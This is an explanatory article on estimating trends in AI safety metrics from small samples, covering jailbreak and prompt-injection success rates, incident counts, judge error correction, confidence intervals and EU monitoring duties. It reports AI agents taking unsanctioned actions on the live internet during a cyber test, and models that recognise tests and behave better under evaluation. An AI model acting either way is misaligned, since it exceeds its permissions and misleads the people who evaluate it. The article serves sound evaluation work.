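# Estimating Trends in AI Safety Metrics from Small Samples

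## Safety indicators and the noise in them

A safety indicator is a number that people track over time as evidence of how safely AI systems behave. Companies publish these numbers when they release a model, government institutes publish them after testing one, and public databases count incidents. Readers compare this year's number with last year's and conclude that AI is getting safer or more dangerous. Many of these numbers rest on a few dozen or a few hundred observations, so they vary considerably even when the true quantity has not changed. To estimate a trend, meaning a lasting change in the true quantity, analysts mostly have to work out how much the number would vary by chance and what else could have shifted it.

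Most indicators are either success rates or incident counts. A success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. In safety testing, a success usually means that an attack worked, so a lower rate is better. Testers deliberately attack a system, which is known as red-teaming, and the attack success rate is the share of attacks that a judge (a person or another model) marks as having produced the unwanted behaviour. For example, the security firm Gray Swan tests models against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or other material that the model reads. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the success rate within 15 attempts was 5.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against the newer Opus 5.

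An incident count is the number of events in a period. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, lists 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024.

### What a reported number estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, imagine a team that tries two attack methods on one system and gets success rates of 65% and 40%. These rates describe the attacks the team ran, but they are only evidence for the claim that the first method works better, because that claim is about attacks nobody has run yet. In statistics, the estimand is the true quantity such a claim is about, and the estimate is the number computed from the data. Here, the estimand is the probability that an attack of a stated kind succeeds, by a stated standard, against a system with stated settings.

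A number is hard to interpret if any of those specifications is missing. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives two rates for Opus 5 on the same benchmark, 0.2% when the attacker has one attempt and 2.0% when the attacker has 15. Both rates can be right because they estimate different things.

An estimate can also differ from its estimand by chance. The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded across 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were independent and the true success rate were 1%, there would still be about a 27% chance (0.99^129) of seeing no successes, so an estimate of zero does not establish that the true rate is zero.

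The distinction between the observed value and the quantity being estimated is less obvious for incident counts. If the question is how many incidents a database lists for 2025, the count of 362 answers it and nothing needs to be estimated. But people who cite the figure usually want to know how incident-prone the year was, and the same underlying conditions could easily have produced 345 incidents or 380. The estimand is then the expected number of incidents under those conditions, and the observed count is a single draw.

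### Two models of chance

Sampling noise is the variation in an estimate that arises because the tester saw only some of the possible cases. The variance of a quantity is the average squared distance from its mean, over all the values chance might give it. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and has the same units as the quantity. The standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate. It measures how much the reported number would typically vary if the tester repeated the whole exercise many times under the same conditions.

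For success rates the usual model is the binomial. It assumes *n* attempts, each with the same probability *p* of success, and no attempt affecting another. The probability of exactly *k* successes is

P(X = k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

The number of successes then has mean np and variance np(1 − p). Dividing by *n* turns successes into a rate, with

estimate p̂ = X / n, standard error = √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n )

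Twelve successes in 100 attacks give an estimate of 12% with a standard error of √(0.12 × 0.88 / 100), or about 3.2 percentage points. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many attacks. Schneier on Security puts OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 20.8% within 15 attempts and the later GPT-5.6 Sol at 20.0%, and calls the two comparable. At a rate near 20%, reducing the standard error to 0.8 points, the difference between the two figures, would take about 2,500 independent cases for either figure alone.

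Counts of events have no fixed number of attempts behind them, or none that anybody knows. The standard starting point is the Poisson model, which assumes that events occur independently of one another at a steady average rate. If the expected number in the period is λ, the probability of exactly *k* events is

P(Y = k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

Here the variance equals the mean, so the standard error of a count is roughly its square root, or about 19 for 362 incidents.

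A confidence interval turns a standard error into a range. A 95% interval comes from a procedure whose ranges contain the estimand 95% of the time over many repetitions. The textbook version is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which for 12 successes in 100 runs gives 5.6% to 18.4%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a software package for small AI evaluations, favors intervals over standard errors alone. However, *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025), a review, cites work by Bowyer and colleagues showing that textbook intervals can be inaccurate with 100 data points or fewer, the sample sizes that matter here. With zero successes, the calculated standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point at 0% and shows no uncertainty.

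The binomial and Poisson models can both go wrong when their assumptions don't hold. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, ran one cyber security challenge 122 times with several AI models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, for a total of 19 actions. The share of runs with such an action was 8.2%, with a binomial standard error of 2.5 percentage points, and the count of 19 actions has a Poisson standard error of 4.4. The binomial model assumes that every run had the same probability of unsanctioned action, which is hardly plausible because 17 of the 19 actions came from a single AI model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. A different mix of AI models would give a different rate even if none of the models had changed. The Poisson model assumes that the actions were independent, but they were clustered in 10 runs, and a clustered count varies more than its square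 root suggests.

### Where a change can come from

When an indicator moves between two dates, the movement has three possible components:

observed change = change in the estimand + change in how it is measured + sampling noise

In symbols, write the number reported at time *t* as y(t) = θ(t) + b(t) + e(t). Here θ is the estimand, *b* is the amount by which the method of measurement pushes the number up or down on average, and *e* is the sampling noise, which averages zero. Subtracting one date from another gives

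y(2) − y(1) = [θ(2) − θ(1)] + [b(2) − b(1)] + [e(2) − e(1)]

Only the first bracket is about safety. The binomial and Poisson models describe the third, which shrinks as the data grow, while the middle bracket does not. If the testers switch to a stricter judge between two rounds, running 10,000 attacks per round instead of 100 will only measure the effect of the new judge more precisely. Chouldechova and colleagues worry mostly about problems of this sort, and they point out that confidence intervals and significance tests do not fix them.

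A constant error cancels when one measurement is subtracted from another, so a biased indicator can still track change. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) rely on this in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, where they prefer trends to absolute figures, provided the measurement method stays fixed. The form of the error also matters, because a database that always catches one incident in ten will, on average, get the percentage growth right but understate the increase in the number of incidents tenfold.

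The AI Index incident count rose by 129, from 233 to 362. Under the Poisson model, the standard error of the difference is √(233 + 362), about 24, so the rise is more than five standard errors and Poisson noise alone is a poor explanation. That leaves the other two terms of the decomposition, which the count alone cannot separate. Our World in Data warns in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) that the database keeps revising its figures, including those for past years, so recent and older years may not be equally complete. Mengesha and colleagues add that raw counts also depend on how readily people report incidents and how much AI is used. Growth in use is a real change if the estimand is total harm, but it confounds the trend if the estimand is harm per use.

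### Six test rounds

To illustrate the third term with invented numbers, suppose a developer tests one AI system every month. Each round uses 100 attacks of the same kind, with the same judge and settings, so the measurement method does not change.

| Round | Successes out of 100 | Distance from the average (9.17) | Contribution to chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | +2.83 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 9 | −0.17 | 0.00 |
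| 3 | 14 | +4.83 | 2.81 |
| 4 | 8 | −1.17 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 7 | −2.17 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 5 | −4.17 | 2.09 |

The attack success rate starts at 12% and ends at 5% six months later. A press release could accurately describe this as a drop of more than half.

Suppose the system never changed and every attack in every round had the same chance of succeeding. The best estimate of that chance is the pooled rate, 55 successes in 600 attacks, or 9.2%. Under the binomial model, the success rate in a round of 100 attacks would have a standard deviation of √(0.092 × 0.908 / 100), about 2.9 percentage points. The highest and lowest of six such rates would differ by about 7 points on average, and in the table they differ by 9. Any single round would have about a 9.5% chance of 5 or fewer successes, as in the last round, but the chance of at least one such round in six would be 45%.

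The chi-squared test puts all six rounds into one figure. For each round it takes the squared distance between the observed and the expected number of successes and divides by the variance that the constant rate implies; then it adds up the results:

χ² = Σ (x − np̂)² / ( np̂(1 − p̂) )

The total is about 6.6. If the rate really was constant, this sum behaves approximately like a chi-squared variable with 5 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of rounds because the data also had to supply the average. Such a variable averages 5 and exceeds 11.1 only one time in twenty. The p-value for 6.6 is about 0.25, which means that a system with an unchanging rate would produce rounds at least this uneven about a quarter of the time. (It does not mean that there is a 25% chance that the rate was constant, which is a different question and needs different inputs.)

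So the fall from 12% to 5% is compatible with no change, but the data don't show that the system failed to improve either. If the true rate had halved, dropping in a straight line from 12% to 6% over the six rounds, this test would find a significant change at the usual 5% level only about 23% of the time with 100 attacks per round. A nonsignificant result is therefore weak evidence that the rate stayed the same.

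The test also ignores the order of the rounds, so chi-squared would still be 6.6 if the six results were shuffled. Anyone who looks at 14, 8, 7, 5 and suspects a real decline is using information that the test discards, and a model of the trend over time can extract more from the same 600 attacks. However, the calculation also relied on some assumptions that favored the developer. Real attacks often come as variations on a few templates that tend to succeed or fail together, which makes the scatter between rounds larger than 2.9 points and weakens the case for a decline.

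### Monitoring duties in EU law

People have to act on numbers like these, in some cases by law. The EU AI Act obliges providers of "high-risk" AI systems to monitor them after release. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires a system that collects, documents and analyses performance data throughout the product's lifetime. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have duties under Article 55, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. These include adversarial testing, which produces success rates, and tracking and reporting serious incidents, which produces incident counts.

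Providers of those models can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Its Measure 3.5, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers monitoring after release and lists eleven example methods. Nearly all are ways of gathering information, such as user feedback, incident forms, bug bounties and watching public forums. Mengesha and colleagues conclude of Article 72 and the code that "neither instrument specifies an analytical methodology". That seems right for monitoring. The code's glossary does mention adequate sample sizes, statistical significance and statistical power as possible signs that a model evaluation is sound, but it does not explain how to compare one month's result with the next.

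The gap matters because, under the code, monitoring helps determine whether a model's risks are acceptable, and a provider that finds them unacceptable must take measures, which can go up to withdrawing the model. A developer with the six rounds above might have raised an alarm at round 3, when the rate jumped from 9% to 14%, and announced a success at round 6. Measure 3.5 gives no way to tell whether either reaction was justified.

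The code has a similar problem where it lets a provider skip independent external evaluation for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on certain capability benchmarks, "within a negligible margin of error", but "negligible" is not defined numerically. On a benchmark of 100 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of 5 points.

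The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The obligations for high-risk systems take effect in December 2027 and August 2028, after a postponement described in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The Commission must adopt guidance on monitoring plans under Article 72, including a template, by 2 September 2027. Article 72 does not specify whether that guidance will cover statistical analysis.

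## What a red-team success rate measures

Before a provider compares its old and new attack success rates, it has to check that both estimate the same thing. Published studies often make this hard. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed studies of jailbreaking, the use of prompts to make a model comply with requests it should refuse, and found that they frequently define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the code they release.

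### The threat model behind a rate

Chouldechova and colleagues define the estimand with a three-part threat model. The success criteria determine which responses count as undesirable behaviour. The goal distribution describes which harmful requests attackers make and how often. The conditions cover the rest of the attack, such as the attacker's resources and whether they developed the attack on the target system or a different one. The estimand is the probability of success on a request drawn at random from the goal distribution.

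A real test uses a list of prompts in place of the goal distribution and a judge in place of the success criteria. The name "attack success rate" is a little misleading, because the rate usually counts goals rather than individual attacks. A tester might attack 50 times with the same goal and record one success for that goal.

A comparison of two success rates supports a claim about safety if it meets two requirements. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the estimands (the quantities the rates are meant to estimate) are worth comparing. Chouldechova and colleagues liken a violation of this to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one, a flaw that no number of patients would fix. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately measures its estimand.

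Poorly chosen prompts alone can make an attack success rate invalid. One published set of 160 "harmful" prompts includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the set's ten prompts about political activities and judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one, be borderline for seven and be plainly fine for two. The study that introduced the set reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With prompts like these, a developer who taught its model to stop refusing innocent questions would see its attack success rate go up.

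### One try or many

The estimand also depends on the number of tries, as the two rates for Opus 5 showed. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that tested two jailbreaking methods on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, and reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The testers generated one response per request for the rival method but 392 for their own, and counted a success if the most promising of the 392 worked. If a request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each try, it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

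To find out how much of the advantage came from the extra tries, Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2. They used the same 100 requests from the MaliciousInstruct dataset and the same 49 settings for how the model picks its words, such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. They collected 49 responses to every request in every setting, about 240,000 per model. On the 13B model, the single-try success rate stayed near 20% in all but the highest-temperature settings, but the rate for at least one success in 49 tries climbed as the settings became more random.

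This happened because more randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above zero, and 49 tries are enough to turn a small chance into a likely success. The pattern was less clear on the 7B model, where the single-try rate also rose with temperature. In a separate test, the team sent the 160 prompts mentioned above to the 7B model without a jailbreak, 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83% of the prompts, the judge marked at least one response as a success. The best of 17 jailbreaking methods in the original study had scored 88% on that model, although with a different judge.

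If prompt *i* succeeds with probability pᵢ on each try and the tries are independent, then

success rate with K tries = average over prompts of [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^K]

The many-try success rate depends on how the pᵢ are spread out as well as on their average. Suppose every prompt has a 1% chance of success per try against one system, while against another, 1% of prompts always succeed and the rest never do. Both systems have a single-try rate of 1%, but with 100 tries per prompt, 63% of prompts succeed at least once against the first (1 − 0.99^100) and still only 1% against the second. Putting the average rate into the formula assumes that all prompts have the same success rate, as in the first system. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) notes that this overstates many-try success whenever prompts differ, by Jensen's inequality, because the curve 1 − (1 − p)^K flattens as *p* grows.

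If the single-try success rate were 0.2% in every scenario, at least one of 15 independent tries would succeed about 3.0% of the time. The reported rate for Opus 5 was 2.0%. The lower rate is consistent with a few scenarios being much easier than the others, but the tries may also not have been independent.

Testers who have already made *n* tries per prompt can estimate the rate for any smaller number *k* without bias. If a prompt had *c* successes, *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses the estimate

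1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. This is the share of all possible groups of *k* tries that contain a success. With 2 successes in 100 tries, the estimate for 10 tries is 19.1%. The formula has nothing to offer when *k* exceeds *n*, which is unfortunate, because a determined attacker can automate thousands of tries and few testers can afford that many for each prompt.

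### Extrapolating to more tries

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose a method called SABER for predicting many-try success from a small number of tries. They assume that the per-prompt success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. It has two parameters, α and β, and its mean is α / (α + β). A small α puts many prompts close to zero. SABER picks the α and β that make the observed success counts most probable, and for a large number of tries *N* the model then implies

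success rate with N tries ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to non-integers. The important part is the exponent. Ten times as many tries multiply the share of unbroken prompts by 10^(−α). The version that performed best starts from the rate measured at *n* tries and applies only this scaling:

success rate with N tries ≈ 1 − (1 − success rate with n tries) × (n / N)^α

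For example, if 100 tries break 40% of prompts and α is 0.3, then 1,000 tries should leave about half of the remaining 60% unbroken, for a success rate of about 70%.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, using three attack methods, two models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts per request in each of the twelve combinations to establish the true curve, then had SABER predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts from only 100 attempts per request. Its predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 points for the baseline, which inserts each request's observed rate into the many-try formula. The baseline underestimates because it predicts that a request with no successes in 100 tries will never succeed. When the attack scrambled the letters of requests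 to GPT-4.1-mini, the true rate according to one judge was 92.6%, while the baseline predicted 77.2% and SABER predicted 89.4%.

In the same experiments, letter scrambling was less successful against GPT-4.1-mini on a single try than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes, but it had overtaken ADV-LLM by 15 tries. A developer who tracked only single-try rates, and not the whole curve, could fix the wrong vulnerability.

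However, a tenfold extrapolation on two fairly small models is limited support for longer extrapolations. Results from *n* tries per prompt give little information about what happens far beyond *n* tries. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that these results determine only the first *n* moments of the distribution of success probabilities (the mean, the mean square and so on), even with infinitely many prompts. With one try per prompt, only the mean is available, which is why the 63% and 1% systems look identical. With 100 tries, a prompt that succeeds on average once in 10,000 tries will show no successes 99% of the time, so it usually can't be distinguished from a prompt that never succeeds. But with 10,000 tries, it will succeed at least once 63% of the time.

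SABER fills this gap with the shape of the beta curve, which fitted acceptably in nine of the twelve combinations. The curve gives no prompt a success rate of exactly zero, so the predicted overall rate always approaches 100% as tries increase. Feng and colleagues describe a variant in which some fraction of prompts is unbreakable and the predicted rate levels off, but a tester with 100 tries per prompt can hardly estimate that fraction. The method also assumes that tries are independent, whereas real attackers learn from their failures and providers can ban them. α and β describe one set of requests under one attack and one judge, so testers must refit them if any of these changes.

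### When the judge is wrong

People rarely read every response in a large test, and a model that judges in their place makes mistakes in both directions. Its sensitivity is the share of real successes that it marks as successes, and its specificity is the share of real failures that it marks as failures. On average,

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose the true success rate is 5% and the judge's sensitivity is 0.90. If its specificity is 0.95, the observed rate is 4.5% + 4.75% = 9.25%. If the testers switch to a judge with the same sensitivity but a specificity of 0.90, the observed rate rises to 14% with no change in the system. When the true rate is low, almost all attacks fail, so even a small error rate on the failures produces many false successes. With the better judge, false successes make up just over half of all reported successes,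 and a perfectly safe system would still score 5%.

Using the same judge does not guarantee that success rates are comparable, because the judge's errors can differ between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example with two systems that both have a true rate of 50%. The judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. On the first system, the judge misses more successful attacks than it wrongly counts, and on the second it does the reverse. They also cite a study in which both judges tended to misclassify a particular safe behaviour of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 as harmful, which rarely happened with other models. A new version of a model can refuse in a new style, so a judge's error rates can shift between test rounds even if the judge stays the same.

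Judges often have high measured error rates. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared a classifier built for the task with three general chat models. The classifier had a sensitivity (the share of successful attacks it detected) of 0.974 and a precision (the share of reported successes that were real) of 0.835. The chat models had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their sensitivity ranged from 0.06 to 0.65, so the worst of them missed 94% of successful attacks. The choice of judge can also reverse a ranking. In a case cited by Chouldechova and colleagues, a rule-based judge put an attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% and 36%.

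Many-try rates make false positives much worse, since a single one is enough to count the prompt as broken. A judge with a specificity of 0.99 sounds excellent, but if its errors are independent it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes a comparison in which an attack that relies on many samples had the highest reported success rate, then fell to last place after a correction for false positives. (SABER predicts the rate that the judge would report, so its forecasts inherit the same problem.)

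That correction multiplied the success rate by the judge's precision, and Gao also recommends adjusting for precision. The adjustment is reasonable as a warning sign but poor for tracking change, because precision depends on the true rate. The judge with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.95 has a precision of 49% when the true rate is 5% and 95% when it is 50%. If a system improves, an old precision figure will be too high. Multiplying by precision also doesn't account for successes that the judge missed.

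### Correcting the rate with human labels

A tester who knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can instead solve the equation for the true rate. This gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a method from 1978:

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Both 9.25% and 14% in the example above become 5%, as they should.

The corrected rate has a larger variance than the observed rate, because the correction divides the noise in the observed rate by the denominator, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) gives a case in which the denominator was about 0.44, which more than doubles the standard error. Testers also have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set of human-labelled responses, which adds more noise. For example, if the observed rate is 14% over 1,000 attacks, and the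 judge's sensitivity and specificity are each estimated at 0.90 from 100 human-labelled responses, the observed rate has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. The corrected rate is 5%, with a standard error of 3.8 points, nearly all of it from the uncertainty in specificity.

More labels on real failures would therefore help most. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a way to divide the labelling effort that narrows the confidence interval. If two rounds share one calibration set and the judge's error rates stay constant, much of this extra noise cancels when the tester subtracts one corrected rate from the other.

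With a weak calibration set, the correction can produce nonsense:

- In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one specificity estimate rested on only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates that used it came out below zero.
- In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 corrected scores exceeded 100%. For 28 of them the entire confidence interval did, so noise is an unlikely explanation and the calibration probably did not fit the data.
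- In *Catching One in Five* (2026), the judge reported no defects at all in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. No formula can recover a true rate from that zero.

Some analysts set negative results to zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does. This does little harm for a single rate, but in a time series it would hide the evidence that the calibration had failed.

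Prediction-powered inference is a different way of combining many cheap labels from a model with a few from people. The tester draws a random sample of the responses, has humans label them, and measures how far the judge's rate is from the human rate on that sample. The difference then corrects the judge's rate on the full set:

estimate = judge's rate on all responses + (human rate − judge's rate) on the sample

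If a judge flags 14% of 1,000 responses, its rate can be corrected using a random sample of 100 that humans also label. If the judge flags 15 of those 100 and humans find 6 successes, the estimate is 14% + (6% − 15%) = 5%. PPI++, a refined version of this method, gives the judge's labels a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how informative they are. With a weight of 0, the estimate is the human rate on the sample, which is 6% here.

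The best-developed advice for small samples comes from *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, the paper behind the evalstats software package. It warns against the common practice of checking that a judge agrees well with humans, then running statistical tests on its raw scores. In simulations with rating scales, false positives (apparent differences between systems that were really equal) were most frequent when agreement was "almost perfect", at 0.80 to 0.90 on the usual measures. Higher agreement did help for yes-or-no verdicts, but with one common agreement measure at 0.81, the tests could still produce false positives about 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%. A judge can agree with people on most cases and still consistently favour one of the systems. Prediction-powered versions of the tests kept false positives near 5%, as long as humans labelled a random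 sample and nobody had tuned the judge on it.

The package reports nothing with fewer than 15 human labels, and the paper recommends at least 30 for each system or condition. It also gives a formula for how many human labels the combined data are worth:

effective labels = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

Here *n* is the number of human labels, *N* is the number of responses, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. The paper advises aiming for ρ² of at least 0.4 and abandoning the judge if ρ² is below about 0.2.

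Those thresholds are demanding when successes are rare. At a true rate of 5%, a judge with sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 has a ρ² of only about 0.25, so 100 human labels in a set of 1,000 responses would give about the same precision as 129 labels without the judge. A random sample of 30 labeled responses would also have a 21% chance of containing no real success. A developer with a fairly safe model will therefore need considerably more labels than the recommended minimum.

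The choice between the two methods for tracking a trend depends on how stable the judge's errors are. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that testers can reuse a Rogan–Gladen calibration for other models if the judge makes the same errors on all of them, whereas PPI++ needs human labels for each model. Rogan–Gladen also works well when the true rate changes. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, its average bias stayed below 0.7 percentage points when the rate differed between the calibration data and the test data, while the paper's own, more efficient method was off by up to 14 points. But the Claude 2.1 example shows that a judge's errors can depend on the model, and then a reused calibration will give wrong estimates with no sign of the error. Collecting human labels for a new random sample in every round is safer if the developer can afford it.

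### Keeping a series comparable

To keep a series of success rates comparable, testers have to hold at least five things fixed.

| What must stay fixed | A change that moves the rate with the same underlying model |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Testers add harmless requests or remove easy ones |
| Attacker skill | More experienced red-teamers take over, or a stronger model writes the attacks |
| Budget | Attackers get 100 tries per request instead of 10 |
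| Judge | The company behind the judge model updates it |
| System settings | Testers use a different temperature or switch off a filter |

Attacker skill is probably the hardest of these to hold constant, because human red-teamers improve with practice. Reusing a saved list of attacks avoids this problem, but developers can train against the list, or it can end up in the training data by accident. The success rate then falls even if the model is just as vulnerable to other attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a developer who trains a new model version on the benchmark, after which an identical test no longer measures the same thing. But if testers replace the old attacks with new ones, a change in the rate could come from the model or from the attacks.

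Evaluators who replace an attack set can partly preserve comparability with earlier results by running the old and new sets on the same system at the same time. Suppose the old set has a success rate of 8% in June and the new set has 20%. The new rate is 2.5 times as high, so a result of 15% on the new set in December would correspond to 6% on the old one. But this conversion factor is itself an estimate. With 100 attacks in each set, its 95% interval runs from about 1.2 to 5.4, and this uncertainty affects every comparison between old-set and new-set results. The factor may also differ for the next model, particularly if the developer has trained on the old set.

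Educational testing has a more refined version of this idea. The textbook chapter Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application* recommends a bank of attacks whose difficulty testers have measured on many models. In its model, the probability that a system resists an attack is

1 / (1 + exp(−a × (robustness − difficulty)))

where *a* measures how sharply the attack separates strong systems from weak ones. Attacks that appear in both the old set and the new one put all the others on a common scale, so testers can retire some attacks each round and still compare the robustness estimates. This works only if the shared attacks keep their difficulty. If developers have patched those attacks in particular, every new model will look more robust than it is.

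Even with a fresh, well-calibrated set, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in normal use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) treats test recognition as an established phenomenon, citing several earlier studies, and examines how it works in open models and whether it changes their safety behaviour. It argues that different benchmarks may measure different forms of awareness, and that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which form they mean.

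A trend could be misleading if newer models are better at recognising tests. Suppose that attacks succeed 10% of the time in normal use, and that a model refuses every request it recognises as a test. If it recognises 20% of test prompts, the measured rate is 8%. If its successor recognises 60%, the measured rate is 4%, so the developer can report half the attack success rate even though users face the same risk. Testers can look for this effect by running the same requests in an obviously artificial format and in one that resembles ordinary use, but equal rates are reassuring only if the model can't recognise the realistic version as a test too.

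## Uncertainty in one rate and in the change between two

After keeping the prompts, judge and settings fixed, a tester still needs to estimate how far chance alone could have moved the rate. This section starts with a single rate because the uncertainty in a comparison of two rates comes from both.

### Intervals for a single rate

Suppose 5 of 100 attacks succeed. The textbook 95% interval, called the Wald interval, runs from 0.7% to 9.3%. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that the average of many independent observations approximately follows a normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve. This approximation is poor when there are few successes, because the count can't go below zero and its distribution is lopsided. The formula also calculates the standard error from the estimate itself, so a sample that happens to contain too few successes gives an interval that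 is both too low and too narrow. With one, two or three successes in 100, the lower limit is negative.

The usual measure of an interval method is its coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value over many repetitions. If the true rate is 1%, a test of 100 attacks has a 37% chance of no successes, in which case the Wald interval is a single point at zero and misses the true rate. The interval also misses in the rare tests with six or more successes, so its coverage is 63% instead of 95%.

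The main simulation evidence for AI evaluations comes from Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova's *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025). They drew true success rates at random between 0 and 100%, generated 80,000 artificial datasets of 3, 10, 30 or 100 observations, and checked how often each method's interval contained the true rate. The nominal 95% Wald interval contained it 92.5% of the time at 100 observations, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data many times, also fell short of 95%. The 92.5% figure is an average over all true rates, and the Wald method is at its worst near zero, where safety testers mostly work. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) shows the same pattern in document search, with average Wald coverage of 85.1% for samples of 20 and coverage close to zero at the extremes.

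Three better methods are easy to compute. The Wilson interval contains every rate *p* that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the estimate, with the standard error calculated at *p* rather than at the estimate. With z = 1.96, this gives

centre = (p̂ + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = [z / (1 + z²/n)] × √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² )

For 5 successes in 100, the interval is centred on 6.7% with a half-width of 4.5 points, so it runs from 2.2% to 11.2%. It is correctly asymmetric around the 5% estimate.

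The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called the exact interval, uses the binomial probabilities directly. Its lower limit is the rate at which 5 or more successes would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper limit is the rate at which 5 or fewer successes would have a 2.5% chance.

The third method is Bayesian. The analyst starts with a prior, a distribution of how plausible each rate is before the test, and updates it with the data to get a posterior. If the prior treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the posterior after *x* successes in *n* attempts is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + *x* and 1 + *n* − *x*. The middle 95% of the posterior is a credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true rate if the prior is right. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) describes a common variant, the Jeffreys interval, which adds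 0.5 instead of 1 to the numbers of successes and failures.

| Method | 5 of 100 | 0 of 100 | Coverage at a true rate of 1%, 100 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.7% to 9.3% | 0% to 0% | 63% |
| Wilson | 2.2% to 11.2% | 0% to 3.7% | 92% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 1.6% to 11.3% | 0% to 3.6% | 98% |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 2.2% to 11.2% | 0% to 3.6% | 92% |

The choice among the last three matters much less than avoiding the first. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals and consider Clopper–Pearson too wide. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) finds the extra width of Clopper–Pearson modest. It prefers the Agresti–Coull interval, which adds two successes and two failures and then applies the Wald formula (7 of 104 gives 1.9% to 11.5%). *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026)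 recommends Wilson for AI agents and claims coverage near the intended level with as few as three runs. That seems slightly optimistic, since the classifier paper found coverage as low as 89% with 11 observations and a true rate of 95% (or, by symmetry, 5%). Clopper–Pearson is safer for claiming that a rate is below some limit, because its coverage never falls below 95% if the attempts are independent.

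A well-constructed interval can still be too wide to be useful. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) stresses that a margin of error should be judged relative to the rate. A margin of 4.5 points would be acceptable for a rate of 50%, but for a rate of 5% it means the system could be nearly twice as vulnerable as reported or less than half as vulnerable.

### Zero successes

When no attack succeeds, the useful number is an upper bound. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no successes in *n* independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. The one-sided 95% bound is the rate at which this chance equals 5%:

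upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

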